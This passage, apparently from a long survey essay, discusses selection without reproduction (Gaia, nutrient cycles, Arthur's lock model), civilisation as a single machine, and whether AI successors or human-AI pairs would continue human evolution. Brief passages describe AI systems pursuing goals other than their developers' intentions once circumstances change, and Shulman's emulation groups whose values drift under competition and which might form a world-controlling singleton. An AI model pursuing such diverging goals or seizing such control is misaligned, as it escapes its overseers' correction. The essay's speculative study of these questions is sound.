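This argument assumes that the changes help, but random changes to a complicated system usually do harm. Doolittle thinks the helpful ones mostly arise as side effects of ordinary selection lower down. For example, bacteria pick up genes from their neighbours, probably because selection favours the viruses and other genetic parasites that carry genes across. These transfers also let bacterial populations adjust quickly to drastic changes, which helps keep the planet's nutrient cycles going. If there were many biospheres, those whose bacteria exchange genes should last longer, even though the exchange arose for other reasons. Bourrat similarly argues in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia* that Gaia could have adaptations if selection acts on its parts, such as ecosystems.

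The second problem is harder. Only 18 of 1,000 fragile systems ended up with all three traits, so a single system would have had less than a 2% chance. Doolittle accepts that a long run of lucky changes in one biosphere is very unlikely beforehand, but replies that it must have happened in ours because we are here to discuss it. He admits that this comes close to anthropic reasoning, which explains an observation by the fact that nobody would be around to observe the alternatives. That may make a stable biosphere less surprising, but it doesn't provide a mechanism that would produce one.

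### The song and the singers

Doolittle and Inkpen (2018), in *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection*, proposed treating a pattern of interaction, rather than the organisms that take part in it, as the unit of selection. They call the idea "it's the song, not the singer". A folk song can last for centuries if people keep learning it, although every singer dies.

Their kind of song is something like the nitrogen cycle, in which different microbes convert nitrogen from one chemical form to another and eventually back again. According to Arthur, the modern cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, while the species that perform its steps have changed a great deal. It keeps going roughly like this:

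1. One group of microbes releases a nitrogen compound as waste.
2. That compound is a resource, so ordinary selection favours microbes with genes for using it.
3. Those microbes release a different compound, which supports the next group.
4. If a species dies out, others with suitable genes can take over its step.

Doolittle and Inkpen describe the cycle as "recruiting" the organisms that carry out its steps. The word needn't imply purpose, because an unfilled step is an opportunity for any microbe that can use it. Organisms keep re-creating the cycle, although it has no offspring.

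A sceptic can accept all four steps and still deny that selection acts on the cycle. On this view, microbes release waste, the waste affects other microbes, and the cycle is the result. Boyle and colleagues call this "byproducts plus feedback" and treat it as the default. They built a computer model to test whether the two views make different predictions.

The model has four species, A to D, which convert a nutrient between three forms. The cycle can be completed by A and B, or by B, C and D. Waste from A and B builds up until it triggers a sudden change in the climate, which suppresses C. When the climate's timescale was ten times as long as the organisms' own, the change came and the A–B cycle displaced the other cycle. When it was twenty times as long, neither happened. Selection within each species was the same for both cycles throughout, so better genes don't explain why the A–B cycle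 won.

This is a reasonable case that the cycles themselves competed, at least in a model built to allow it. It doesn't support the idea that such competition is good for life, since the average amount of nutrient fell after the A–B cycle won.

### Systems that fail and try again

*Survival of the Systems* (Lenton, Kohler and colleagues, 2021) extends persistence-based selection to ecosystems and societies. It defines this selection as differences in how long non-reproducing things persist, which make traits that promote persistence more common among the survivors. The main units are feedback loops that sustain themselves. *Sphagnum* moss, for example, makes the ground acidic and waterlogged, which stops trees from growing and leaves the bog to the moss. Grasslands burn easily, and the fires kill young trees and let the grass return. These loops are properties of the whole ecosystem rather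 than of any single plant.

No organism has to sacrifice fitness for these loops to form. The moss grows in the way that benefits it, and the bog is a by-product. This avoids the usual difficulty with group selection, that non-cooperators outcompete cooperators within each group.

Lenton and colleagues also describe sequential selection, a way for a single system to become more stable. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby demonstrated the principle with a system that rewired itself at random whenever it went outside set limits, and stopped changing once it found an arrangement that stayed within them. One system is enough because the comparison is between its successive states. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) treats sequential selection and survival alone as the two main types of persistence-based selection.

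Ashby's system retained nothing each time it rewired, so it couldn't build on an earlier success. Living systems and societies often do retain something. In the northern Pueblo region of the south-western United States, people made at least four attempts at a stable political order, and each ended in violence and the break-up of communities. But many of the people and much of their culture survived each time. Around 1300 they settled into a fairly stable order, which lasted until the Spanish invaded two centuries later. The sequence fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people remembered what had gone wrong and tried to avoid it.

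Lenton and colleagues are cautious in their review about how much adaptation these processes can produce. In their comparison of mechanisms, sorting by stability produces no new adaptations, selection of patterns may produce them (the entry is "Yes?"), and sequential selection produces them only if no collapse wipes out the earlier gains. They also think sequential selection is too slow to explain recent cultural change, probably because it can't combine useful innovations that arose in different systems.

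### Picking a lock with one set of wheels

Arthur's 2026 paper gives the most precise account of how a single thing could adapt. It starts from a lock that Dawkins imagined, which has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning every wheel on every try will almost never open the lock, but leaving each correct letter in place and spinning only the others will open it quickly.

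In the formulas below, *b* is the number of letters, *L* is the number of wheels, and *p* is the chance that a wrong wheel becomes correct on one try, which is 1/26 here.

| Method | Expected number of tries | Time at one try a second |
|---|---|---|
| Spin every wheel each time | *b*^*L* | About 10^25 years |
| Keep correct letters, which must come in order | *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) | Just under 10 minutes |
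| Keep correct letters, in any order | About (ln *L* + 0.577)/*p* | About a minute and a half |

Only one lock is involved. Extra locks hardly help someone who spins every wheel, because each additional wheel multiplies the number of tries needed by 26. A trillion random tries would be enough to open a lock with about eight wheels. Arthur uses this to argue against a "lucky Gaia", the idea that one of the galaxy's many planets was bound to regulate itself by chance. A trillion planets are too few if regulation needs many separate parts to be right at once.

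He concludes that three conditions are enough for what he calls cumulative selection:

- A thing's features vary randomly over time.
- Some of its states last longer than others.
- The features don't vary so fast that it loses its gains.

The third condition replaces inheritance. In the version of the lock where letters must come in order, the method fails if each correct wheel has more than about a 4% chance of being spun again on each try. Lewontin's conditions are a special case in which the thing is a whole population and its state is the list of its members' traits.

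Pando meets the conditions whatever we count as its offspring. New trunks come up in new places, some places suit them better than others, and each trunk comes up within 30 or 40 metres of an older one, so the grove stays on good ground once it reaches it. Another of Arthur's examples is DaisyWorld, an imaginary planet that Lovelock and Andrew Watson devised in 1983. White daisies reflect sunlight and cool the planet, while black ones absorb it and warm the planet. If the planet is too hot, a mix with more white daisies lasts longer than one with many black daisies, because the extra heat from the black ones stops the daisies growing. The planet therefore settles near a temperature that suits both.

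The lock makes selection without reproduction look easier than it is, because most of its speed comes from the user's rule of holding correct letters in place. In DaisyWorld, the daisies' response to heat plays the same role, but we can't assume that every system has an equivalent. A lock also survives any number of wrong guesses, while a biosphere that freezes solid after one can't try again. Arthur points out that his conditions, like Lewontin's, assume that the entity doesn't go extinct.

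Arthur's definition may also cover too much, as he partly admits. He includes the training of a neural network, whose weights do change less as its errors shrink. But the training algorithm calculates which changes to the weights will reduce the error and makes them, so most of the change isn't random. Arthur excludes learning French because nobody learns it by talking random gibberish until a French person answers, and that reason seems to exclude training a network too.

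He thinks something that never reproduces can be selected, but as part of a broader process of which natural selection is one form. He doesn't claim that Pando or Gaia evolves by natural selection, and he is happy for biologists to keep the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce. A digital successor that never reproduces would continue the same kind of process only if "the process" means the broader one.

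### A cause or a description?

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues made an even broader proposal in 2023, called selection for function, which covers minerals and stars as well as living things. They argued that wherever parts combine in many different ways, the combinations that help a system persist tend to accumulate. They suggested that Darwinian selection might be a special case.

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* that selection for function is a description of a real pattern, useful mainly where reproduction is absent or hard to trace, and not a separate cause. They apply this to sexual reproduction, which looks wasteful because a female who reproduces without a male doesn't have to spend half her effort on sons. Yet species that give up sex tend not to last. One can explain this by saying that sexual populations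 persist because they keep more genetic variety, or by following the individuals, their genes and their parasites generation by generation. Thomas and colleagues regard these as descriptions of one process on different timescales, with the detailed one supplying the causes.

That seems right for anything whose parts reproduce, which includes most of the biological examples. It is less clear for the cycles in the model by Boyle and colleagues, where no gene in the winning cycle had an advantage over its counterpart in the losing one. But even there, the winning cycle won because of the climate's effect on species C, and an account of that effect could omit selection between cycles without leaving out any physical event.

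Thomas and colleagues also say that selection for function suits only systems of which many variants exist side by side, and so doesn't suit the biosphere, although their own comparison table lists Gaia as an example. Arthur thinks one system is enough. They disagree partly because they want to explain different things. We need many systems to count if we want to explain why durable ones are common, but one system's history is enough to explain how it came to have its present features, provided that good changes lasted longer than bad ones.

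### Have humans forsaken natural selection?

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, put the persistence view to a different use. People often say that natural selection shaped humans to spread our genes, but that we now keep dogs and decorate our living rooms instead of having the fifty children we could each afford. They usually mean this as a warning that if developers select AI systems for good behaviour in one set of circumstances, the systems may not pursue what the developers intended once circumstances change.

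Grace questioned whether humans have failed. She argued that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist. Copying genes is one way to keep existing, and being a memorable idea or a rock at the bottom of a mountain are others. By that measure humans could be doing astonishingly well, because we might spread to other galaxies and last an extremely long time, though she also saw a large chance that we would wreck that future.

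One reader replied that what selection favours is best described in general as persistence, or continued existence in roughly the same shape, and that humanity was obviously a massive success by that standard. The second claim is premature, because our species is around 300,000 years old and the nitrogen cycle is about 9,000 times older. Grace's case depends on what humans may do later, but selection can only have acted on what has already lasted.

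Another reader objected to looking for selection's true aim. The history of life is what we would expect whether selection favoured DNA molecules, anything that works like DNA, or anything that goes on existing and spreading. These measures of success have agreed so far. But if people moved to a different genetic molecule, uploaded themselves into computers or passed their values to AI successors, the result would be a triumph by some measures and a total failure by others, and we can't tell from the past which measure to use.

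A third reader was sure that building an AI successor would matter far more in evolution than fathering a thousand children. That holds only if the successor counts as a continuation of its builder, which is the point in dispute. The reader who had endorsed persistence conceded that it was unclear what makes something at one time "the same" as something at another.

### What makes it the same system?

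We can count a deer's fawns without deciding what a deer is for, but to measure a system's lifetime we first have to decide what would end it. Lenton and colleagues say that a system collapses when it loses its identity, which they define as whatever it has to keep in order to be considered the same system. This definition is sensible, but it leaves each observer to decide what the system has to keep.

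The choice can determine whether there is any selection at all. The fragile systems, which collapse at 10% a century, could be societies where nine collapses out of ten bring down the government but leave most of the people, their language and their customs. If a society is its government, the rate is still 10%, but if it is its people and customs, only the tenth collapse counts and the rate is 1%. On that second definition, the "fragile" societies are exactly as durable as the others, so their share stays at 50% and there is no selection. The Pueblo history can likewise be read as four failures and a success or as one tradition that lasted throughout.

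It isn't always clear what counts as one entity in biology either. In the model by Boyle and colleagues, both cycles use species B, so they could be counted as two cycles or as one with a side branch. Boyle and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle this by looking at the cycles' internal workings, and think it is even harder with real cycles, which are far more entangled. They propose separating cycles by their effects on something outside them, in this case the climate. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle instead treated all of life as one individual because it shares a common ancestor. That gives a clear boundary, but life then counts as the same individual however much it changes, as long as any descendant is alive.

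The results for the four imagined successors differ greatly depending on the standard used. The loose standard in the table requires only that some organised system started by humans still maintains itself. The middle standard requires that human memories, ideas or customs still guide what the system does. The strict standard requires living human bodies that reproduce.

| Successor | Loose | Middle | Strict |
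|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations | Same | Same | Different |
| AI systems trained on human writing | Same | Same, while they still use what they learned from it | Different |
| Human and AI pairs | Same | Same | Same, while the human partner lasts |
| Machines with no human data | Same | Different | Different |

Someone who wants to say that humanity will persist can therefore choose the loose standard, which includes all four, and someone who wants to deny it can choose the strict one, which excludes three of them. But if machines with no human data continue humanity because humans started them, then so does a colony of bacteria that a spacecraft accidentally leaves on another planet. The strict standard comes close to excluding too much. If it were slightly stricter and required bodies like ours, it would imply that our fish ancestors failed to persist when they evolved into us.

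The middle standard seems closer to what most people have in mind, and it is the closest to Doolittle and Inkpen's songs. We can check whether a nitrogen cycle continues because it has definite steps, but nobody has written down the steps of human culture. Without that list, we couldn't use the standard to decide whether human culture had continued in a population of AI systems, which might keep our mathematics for a million years after dropping our jokes, our religions and our idea of a family.

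Persisting also isn't enough for selection, even once we have fixed the standard. An emulation that runs in a vault without changing might outlast every other system on the list. If there were other vaults and some failed, it could be one of the survivors in a sorting process. But its features don't vary, so by Arthur's conditions it can't adapt. An emulation that altered itself, kept the alterations that helped it survive and discarded the rest could adapt without copying itself. After enough alterations, though, it might share very little with the person whose brain was scanned, and we would have to decide again whether it had persisted.

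## Is civilisation a single machine of which people are parts?

Dawkins regarded a body as a vehicle, a machine that preserves and spreads the genes inside it. In *Replicators and Vehicles*, he wrote that if we insist on talking about purposes, all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA. People have built houses, courts, power stations and computers, and many would soon die without them, so the machine may extend beyond the body. On the supermachine framing, people, institutions and technology form one larger machine, much as genes and cells form a body.

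If civilisation is a single machine and that machine is what lasts, a digital successor could continue the process by keeping it running, whether or not it had human genes or counted as anyone's descendant. Several writers have described such a machine, but they disagree about what it consists of, and so about what would end it.

### From the megamachine to the technium

In *The First Megamachine*, the historian Lewis Mumford argued that the first great machine consisted entirely of people. By his account, the builders of the Great Pyramid had ramps, levers and sledges but no wheels or pulleys. They relied on about 100,000 labourers with narrowly defined tasks, and on a chain of officials who passed down the king's orders unaltered. Mumford estimated the power of this "megamachine" at 10,000 horsepower. It depended on people obeying the king, and when royal power failed it "went dead". Its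 parts could regroup in smaller units, as the soldiers of a beaten army may, but Egypt took centuries to reunite. The same arrangement could start again wherever an army, a bureaucracy and a priesthood served one ruler, and Mumford thought modern technology had eventually given it an impersonal form.

Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) counts technology as part of a global organism. A snail's shell contains no living cells but belongs to the snail because the snail's cells made it, and Stock thought machines belong to the organism in the same way. Moravec's review of the book, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, describes goods and energy flowing through the organism's roads, pipes and cables, and a memory held in minds, libraries and data banks. Stock expected it to survive any local disaster, and even wars and plagues that covered a continent. Moravec mostly agreed, but complained that Stock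 had overlooked the "eggs in one basket" drawback of being a single organism. A nuclear war could kill it, and so might a failure that spread through the whole network, like past financial crashes and power cuts but worse.

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, counts people, their artefacts, and the plants and animals they farm as parts of a superorganism. Heylighen, a cyberneticist, compares telecommunication channels to nerves. He calls the whole alive because it produces its own parts: people use tools to raise more people, and people and tools together make more tools. It doesn't need offspring to count as alive, just as a person doesn't. By his definition, the superorganism would die if it could no longer replace worn-out parts. He says that whether society is strictly a superorganism matters less than whether it helps to treat it as one. That caution seems wise. According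 to the bibliography *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, he and the psychologist Donald Campbell had concluded in 1995 that humanity was not yet a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to becoming one.

People are barely part of the machine at all in the version by Kevin Kelly, a writer at *Wired* magazine. Kelly (2007), in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, uses "technium" for technology as a whole system, in which each technology is like a species. People are its parents or, according to The Technium's *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*, the glands that reproduce it. (The Technium is also the name of Kelly's blog.)

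The technium would die if its technologies went extinct, and Kelly claims that they almost never do. About 5,000 Americans still chip flint arrowheads, probably making a million a year. The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* gives Greek fire as a rare exception. The recipe for this Byzantine weapon, which burned on water, is lost. We know about Greek fire only because people wrote about it, and nobody can count the techniques that disappeared without a record, so losses may be much more common than Kelly thinks. The technium would also stop if people died out because, as Kelly accepts, no technology can yet reproduce or sustain itself.

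### Do civilisations vary, reproduce and inherit?

Selection among earlier deer shaped the deer's body. A civilisation, however large and well organised, is a comparable machine only if selection among earlier civilisations shaped it too.

Civilisations vary, and a few have had something like offspring. Heylighen suggests that Britain reproduced when its colonies in North America and Australia became independent, since they inherited its language, customs and technologies. He compares the colonies to the offshoots of a vine, which depend on the parent plant until they have their own roots. But he says societies rarely reproduce.

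Stewart (2000), in *Evolution's Arrow*, thinks competition between societies has had a clear result. Nation states have taken the place of tribal societies across most of the world, and he treats this as proof that states are superior in evolutionary terms. The replacement did happen, but it doesn't tell us what was selected. In any given place, one of several things may have occurred:

- The members of the tribal society died or fled, and settlers from the state took the land.
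- The state conquered them and imposed its institutions, but they stayed and had children.
- They copied the state's institutions, perhaps in order to resist it.

Only the case with settlers resembles one herd of deer outlasting another. After a conquest or a change of institutions, the people survive, often with much of their culture, and a set of institutions has multiplied, much as a virus spreads between hosts. Mumford thought the megamachine spread this way, because kings imposed it by force. A defender of selection among societies can reply that a society whose institutions others copy has left more "offspring" than one that nobody copies. That is a reasonable way to count, but it makes institutions the units of selection, not societies. The fact that states won doesn't show which description fits. To find out, historians would need to know who lived in each place afterwards and whose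 customs they followed, for many societies that collapsed and many that didn't.

Selection by replacement alone would also be slow. Suppose a practice halves a society's risk of collapse, from 10% to 5% per generation, and the surviving societies resettle the empty territory in proportion to their numbers. The practice would take about 80 generations, or 2,000 years, to spread from 10% of societies to 90%. Copying can be much faster. Japan adopted many Western institutions within a few decades in the late nineteenth century, without its society being replaced.

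A further problem with Stock's and Heylighen's global versions is that world society, like Gaia, is the only one of its kind and has no parent. Heylighen requires an organism to make all its own parts, which rules out countries and firms because they bring in people, goods and knowledge from outside. He concludes that only world society passes. So the better a civilisation fits his definition, the less selection among such organisms can have shaped it.

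According to Moravec, Metaman evolves through internal competition instead. People invent devices and methods, the market sorts them, and the successful ones spread through the whole. He thought this was already perhaps a million times as fast as ordinary Darwinian evolution. It's a plausible account of technical change, but it makes the devices and methods the units of selection. A deer's body mostly suppresses competition among its parts, whereas Metaman depends on it. (A global civilisation might still be selected for how long it lasts, without any offspring, but then the comparison with bodies does no work.)

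### People belong to more than one whole

Each of a deer's cells belongs to one deer, but a person can belong to several groups, some of which only partly overlap. A nurse in Brussels, for example, may belong to a family, a hospital, a trade union, a church, a city and a country. She can also resign from the hospital or emigrate. Heylighen notes that cells specialise early and irreversibly, while people can change roles as demand changes. He therefore compares society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive on their own, rather than to an ant nest.

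The overlap matters because the usual ways of measuring group selection assume that each individual is in only one group. Suppose two countries each have the same mix of two religions, and everyone in one religion cooperates while nobody in the other does. If we divide people by country, the groups have identical averages, so there can be no selection between them. If we divide people by religion, all the variation lies between groups. Neither division is wrong, but the amount of group selection depends on which one we use. This problem doesn't arise for a deer's cells, because each cell belongs to only one deer.

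People also have their own children. A muscle cell's genes can reach the next generation of deer only through the eggs or sperm of its deer or that deer's relatives, so they gain nothing by competing with the rest of the body. A citizen's genes don't depend on the state in this way, and a person can often do well at the expense of the group. Heylighen calls human society "still an ambivalent system" for this sort of reason. But he also points out that most people now depend entirely on society for food, water and shelter, and that even a birth usually involves hospitals and machinery. This dependence may be making people more like cells, although they can still gain by cheating the group.

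So "machine" seems a reasonable description of how closely people depend on each other, but a poor guide to what selection has acted on.

### Replacing the people one at a time

Suppose civilisation is nonetheless a single machine with people as its parts. It has already survived the replacement of nearly all of them. Almost everyone who was alive in 1910 has died, but the Bank of England and the Catholic Church still exist. If the machine is the unit of selection, it shouldn't matter what the new parts are made of, as long as they do the same work.

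A port could replace its crane drivers with AI systems, then its clerks, its lawyers and finally its managers. Ships would load and unload every day, and there would be no particular day when the port closed and a different one opened. If the same happened in mines, farms, factories and ministries, the whole machine could outlast its last human part. On this view, human extinction would be something like a body losing its original cells.

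The comparison with a body is weaker than it looks, though. When a deer replaces its skin, the new cells descend from its own cells and carry the same genome. Children who take over their parents' jobs fit this fairly well. An AI system that takes over a clerk's job is more like an artificial hip, and no animal has lived through the replacement of all its parts with artificial ones. Gradual change doesn't guarantee survival either. In petrified wood, minerals have gradually replaced a tree's tissue, sometimes preserving the shapes of individual cells, but nobody thinks the tree is still alive. There is a better case that the port survives, because it keeps working throughout.

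To pass Heylighen's test, artefacts would also have to make all the other artefacts without people. Kelly notes that computers already help to design chips and robots help to build robots, and he sees no reason why people should always have to do the rest. Mumford was more sceptical and warned that automated factories still need people, even if those people are out of sight.

People in Heylighen's superorganism want things as well as produce them. He thinks its goals come from public demand, which markets turn into prices that suppliers use to decide what to make. If AI systems replaced every worker but wanted nothing, the superorganism would have no goals once the people were gone. If they wanted only electricity and computer chips, bakeries, schools and maternity wards would close, and ports, if they stayed open, would handle very different cargo.

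### What if the machine is for its parts?

The empty schools suggest an objection to the whole argument from replacement, which is that people may be the purpose of civilisation as well as parts of it.

Dawkins's own account gives this some support, because a vehicle, in his sense, preserves something it contains. Suppose someone could replace every cell in a deer with a cell carrying another species' genes, and the deer somehow kept running. The vehicle would be intact, but it would no longer preserve the genes that built it. Similarly, if people are the passengers in civilisation, a civilisation that kept running without them would no longer preserve what it had carried.

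Someone who accepts the supermachine framing can reply that the passengers are the institutions, knowledge and designs, which would survive the change. The framing allows this, but anyone who uses it to argue that humanity would continue then needs to explain why these passengers count and people don't. The comparison with bodies doesn't explain this, because civilisation has no single thing that is in all its parts the way genes are in every cell of a body.

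In *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, published on The Technium, Kelly anticipates a global superorganism of humans and machines, but says it could form only if humans benefited directly as well as the whole. His example is Google, which people use because it helps them and which improves as they use it. This condition may well hold while the system needs people to take part, but Moravec expected that need to end. He thought automation was already pushing people out of productive work, and that they could hope for a comfortable retirement or for help restructuring themselves into something more useful.

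In a comfortable retirement, people would no longer be working parts of the machine, but it would still serve them. Moravec doesn't explain what would keep it serving them. The comparison with bodies isn't encouraging, since bodies routinely kill cells they don't need.

### Copies that accept deletion

Groups of brain emulations could be much more like bodies than any human society is. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He thinks such groups would have large economic advantages, which come from a procedure like this:

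1. The group saves an emulation's state when it is rested and working at its best.
2. Whenever a short task comes up, a fresh copy of that state does the work and then accepts deletion, which frees the hardware for the next copy.
3. To improve the saved state, the group trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways, builds the next version from the most productive ones and deletes the rest.
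4. The group tests each saved state for loyalty, and no copy runs for long enough to change its mind.

Shulman thinks using fresh copies could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would refuse to work this way.

Competition would then favour the groups that didn't refuse. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, making another copy is profitable, so wages fall and rents rise until they are equal, say at $1 an hour. A superorganism whose members produce $1.20 an hour can pay more than $1 for hardware, and as it expands it drives the rent above what other emulations can afford. Laws could stop this in one country, but Shulman thinks an emulation economy might double in weeks, so any country that allowed superorganisms could soon overtake the rest.

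Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would let them agree to be deleted. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He admits that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a deleted copy leaves behind siblings, not a later version of itself. Someone might still regard being deleted and replaced with a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. The argument needs very few volunteers, since one suitable person could supply any number of copies.

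If this happened, minds would be parts of a larger machine shaped by selection, because the comparison with a body would hold in most of the places where it fails for nations. Each copy would belong to one group. The saved state would act as the germ line, and the working copies, like skin cells, would pass nothing on to the next generation. Nearly all the variation would lie between groups.

The argument depends on emulation, fierce competition and weak regulation. If those conditions held, it would be fairly convincing, and the result might not stay human for long. When a group keeps whichever copies work best, it also discards anything in the original person that doesn't help with the work. Shulman expects competitive pressure to spread changes that raise output, even if they alter the emulations' values or risk driving them insane.

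### When nothing is left to compete with

Shulman thinks superorganisms might avoid this by forming a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. Two rival groups could set up inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors would watch for treaty breaches and be regularly reset to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take other secrets home. The same technique could enforce a permanent tyranny.

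In *One Big Orgainsm* (his spelling), Tyler considers companies and governments merging until one organism covers the planet. Natural selection between dominant organisms would then end because there would be only one. Alternatively, one organism could make many copies of itself, wipe out its rivals and check every new copy for mutations.

Tyler sees several ways in which selection might persist or return:

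- Cells or other components could still compete inside the organism, although it might keep this competition at a low level.
- Parasites and symbionts could go on evolving unless the organism eliminated or controlled them all. Humans have not come close to getting rid of their own.
- The organism could break up, and its pieces could start to compete again.
- If life spread to other planets and stars, the organism might be unable to hold together.

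Distance looks like the hardest of these to overcome. A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a colony there could change a good deal before anyone elsewhere noticed, let alone corrected it. Parasites are also a serious threat, because a uniform organism would have the same weaknesses everywhere. Tyler is probably right that a single organism could suspend selection at the top level, but it would have to keep working to prevent selection from resuming.

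Moravec said he would have more confidence in Metaman when there were several of them, across the solar system or around nearby stars. If a disaster destroyed one, others could survive, but they could also vary, multiply and compete. A single organism would avoid this competition but lack the backup that Moravec wanted.

A successor that merged into one organism might therefore descend from humanity in an unbroken line, keep everything it had inherited, and still end continuation in kind. Tyler expects that it would change only when it decided to, and that nothing would force it to improve.

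### The four successors in the machine

If civilisation is a supermachine with people as its parts, whether a digital successor continues the same process depends less on what the successor is made of than on when it arrives. An AI system that takes over a job in a working ministry replaces a part of the existing machine. If the ministry has already collapsed and the AI system starts another, it has built a new machine, even if it follows the old ministry's rules.

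| Successor | If it replaces people in working institutions | If it starts after they have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations | Same machine, new parts | New machine, probably with familiar customs |
| AI systems trained on human writing | Same machine, new parts | New machine, perhaps modelled on the old one |
| Human and AI pairs | Same machine, with people still in it | New machine with some of the old parts |
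| Machines with no human data | Only for physical work | New machine |

The table omits a single emulation in a vault because it is not part of a larger machine. A large population of emulations could fill nearly every role in the old institutions, including that of wanting things, because they would start with human tastes, such as a liking for music and company. They would keep these tastes at least until competition of the kind Shulman describes removed them.

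It is less certain that AI systems trained on human writing would want anything. They could run the ministry, and on the single-machine view it would still be the same ministry. But if they only kept filling orders placed by people who had since died, it would be hard to say what the machine was for.

The human-AI pairs are the only case in which living people clearly remain parts of the machine, so the objection about passengers is weakest there. It could still apply if the AI partners took over all the work and decisions, because the human partners would then be in the same position as Moravec's pensioners.

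Machines with no human data couldn't take over a bank or a court without learning from people how it worked, and they would then have human data. They might still run a mine or a power station. Kelly's version applies to them differently than the others do, because the technium consists of technologies. People designed these machines, so the technium would continue in them even if everything else about human civilisation had gone.

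## Will AI systems evolve on their own, merge with humans, or stay under human breeding?

Several times in the history of life, things that reproduced separately have become parts of a new whole that reproduces as one, which biologists call a transition in individuality. The ancestors of our own cells once lived alone, so people could also become parts of a larger whole, even though a citizen today is unlike a cell in a body because she can leave her country, belong to several groups and have children of her own. If humans and AI systems went through such a transition, selection would act on a new kind of unit that included people. AI systems might instead evolve as a separate population, or they might go on changing as crops do, with people choosing which ones to copy.

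### Two cells that became one

The cells of animals, plants and fungi come from a partnership between two microbes. One was a bacterium. The other was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a different branch of life. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) gives the likely sequence:

1. The two microbes lived in a loose association, and each reproduced by itself.
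2. For a long time they evolved against each other, as hosts and parasites do.
3. The archaeon engulfed the bacterium, or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. From then on they reproduced together.
4. Selection acted on the combined cell, and the partners came to depend on each other.

When an archaeon and a bacterium merged, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Mitochondria still copy their own DNA, but human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Biologists call this kind of transition "egalitarian" because the partners were unrelated, not because they ended up equal. In a "fraternal" transition, relatives stay together, as when dividing cells formed the first many-celled bodies.

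Selection can act on combined cells only if they vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, and it's hard to see how they got those properties except through selection on combined cells. Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the surroundings can supply these properties at first, acting as what he calls a scaffold. In one of his examples, bacteria in a pond can reach oxygen only by growing in mats around reeds. When a mat gets too heavy and dies, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. That other mat has in effect left an offspring, although mats can't reproduce on their own.

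Rainey's laboratory built a scaffold for two strains of one bacterium, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of the two, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 wells that were furthest from yellow and started two new wells from each of the remaining 30, with about 100 cells per well. Green cells grow faster than red ones, so when the researchers picked 30 wells at random instead, every community was green after 35 rounds. When they picked by colour, yellow communities survived. Rainey expects that if this selection continued, the cells would evolve ways of keeping the mixture right by themselves. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment showed only that selection on communities works while somebody imposes it.

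A government could in theory do the same to human societies by assigning people to groups, stopping them from moving or having children with outsiders, and splitting each group that reached some target. Rainey doubts that such groups could ever manage without the government, because individuals would gain by breaking the rules. He thinks a partnership between humans and AI would be much easier to set up, since it only requires copying software.

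### AI that children inherit

In his 2026 paper, Rainey compares three ways in which AI could become involved in human evolution.

| Scenario | What has offspring | New unit of selection? |
|---|---|---|
| AI lasts without offspring and changes which people have children | People | No |
| AI lineages reproduce and form alliances with humans | People and AI, at first separately | Yes, if their offspring stay together |
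| Parents pass AI on to their children | The human-AI pair | Yes |

The last column depends on whether the human and the AI have offspring *as a pair*. An AI system that ran a country's schools and hospitals for a thousand years could greatly change human evolution, but no child would belong to a new human-AI pair descended from its parents' pair. Rainey discusses a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in partnership with a particular AI system. People's fitness would then depend on the partnership, but the partnership still wouldn't reproduce.

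AI lineages that reproduced on their own would be in much the same position as the two microbes. Their interests could diverge from ours, so people would need ways to choose good partners and punish bad ones. If the partnerships lasted, and the human partners' offspring reliably ended up with the AI partners' offspring, selection could act on the combination.

In the remaining scenario, AI systems don't start out as independent lineages. A law or custom ensures that each child gets a copy of the parents' AI system, including what it has learned from living with them. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions on them. The system doesn't have to enter eggs or sperm. Rainey regards this as the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces something and then makes it part of its own reproduction. A transmissible cancer also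 arises within a lineage, but it then reproduces independently of it.

He thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does with mitochondria. If children got mitochondria from both parents, the two sets could compete inside the child, and harmful mutations could spread.

Families can hand down hammers too, and people with good hammers might well have more surviving children. Rainey accepts this similarity between hammers and AI systems, but replies that a hammer hardly responds to its owner. An AI system can learn from a person and immediately change what that person does, so the two could come to depend on each other quickly.

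In 2023 he called this kind of transition "imminently realizable". That's fair for the copying, but selection would be much harder to start, because families' systems would have to differ and stay different. Suppose the supplier's yearly update removes a fifth of the difference between each family's system and the average. After 25 years, when the children are having children, only 0.4% of the original difference remains, so selection has almost nothing to act on in the AI half of the pair.

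Human generations are also long. If an inherited system gave its owners 10% more children, it would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to spread from 1% of families to half of them. People could become dependent on AI much sooner, but the cause would be habit, convenience or law.

### Firms with offspring

Selection could act faster on firms. They vary and compete, but they don't usually leave daughter firms that resemble them. Rainey thinks portable AI could change this:

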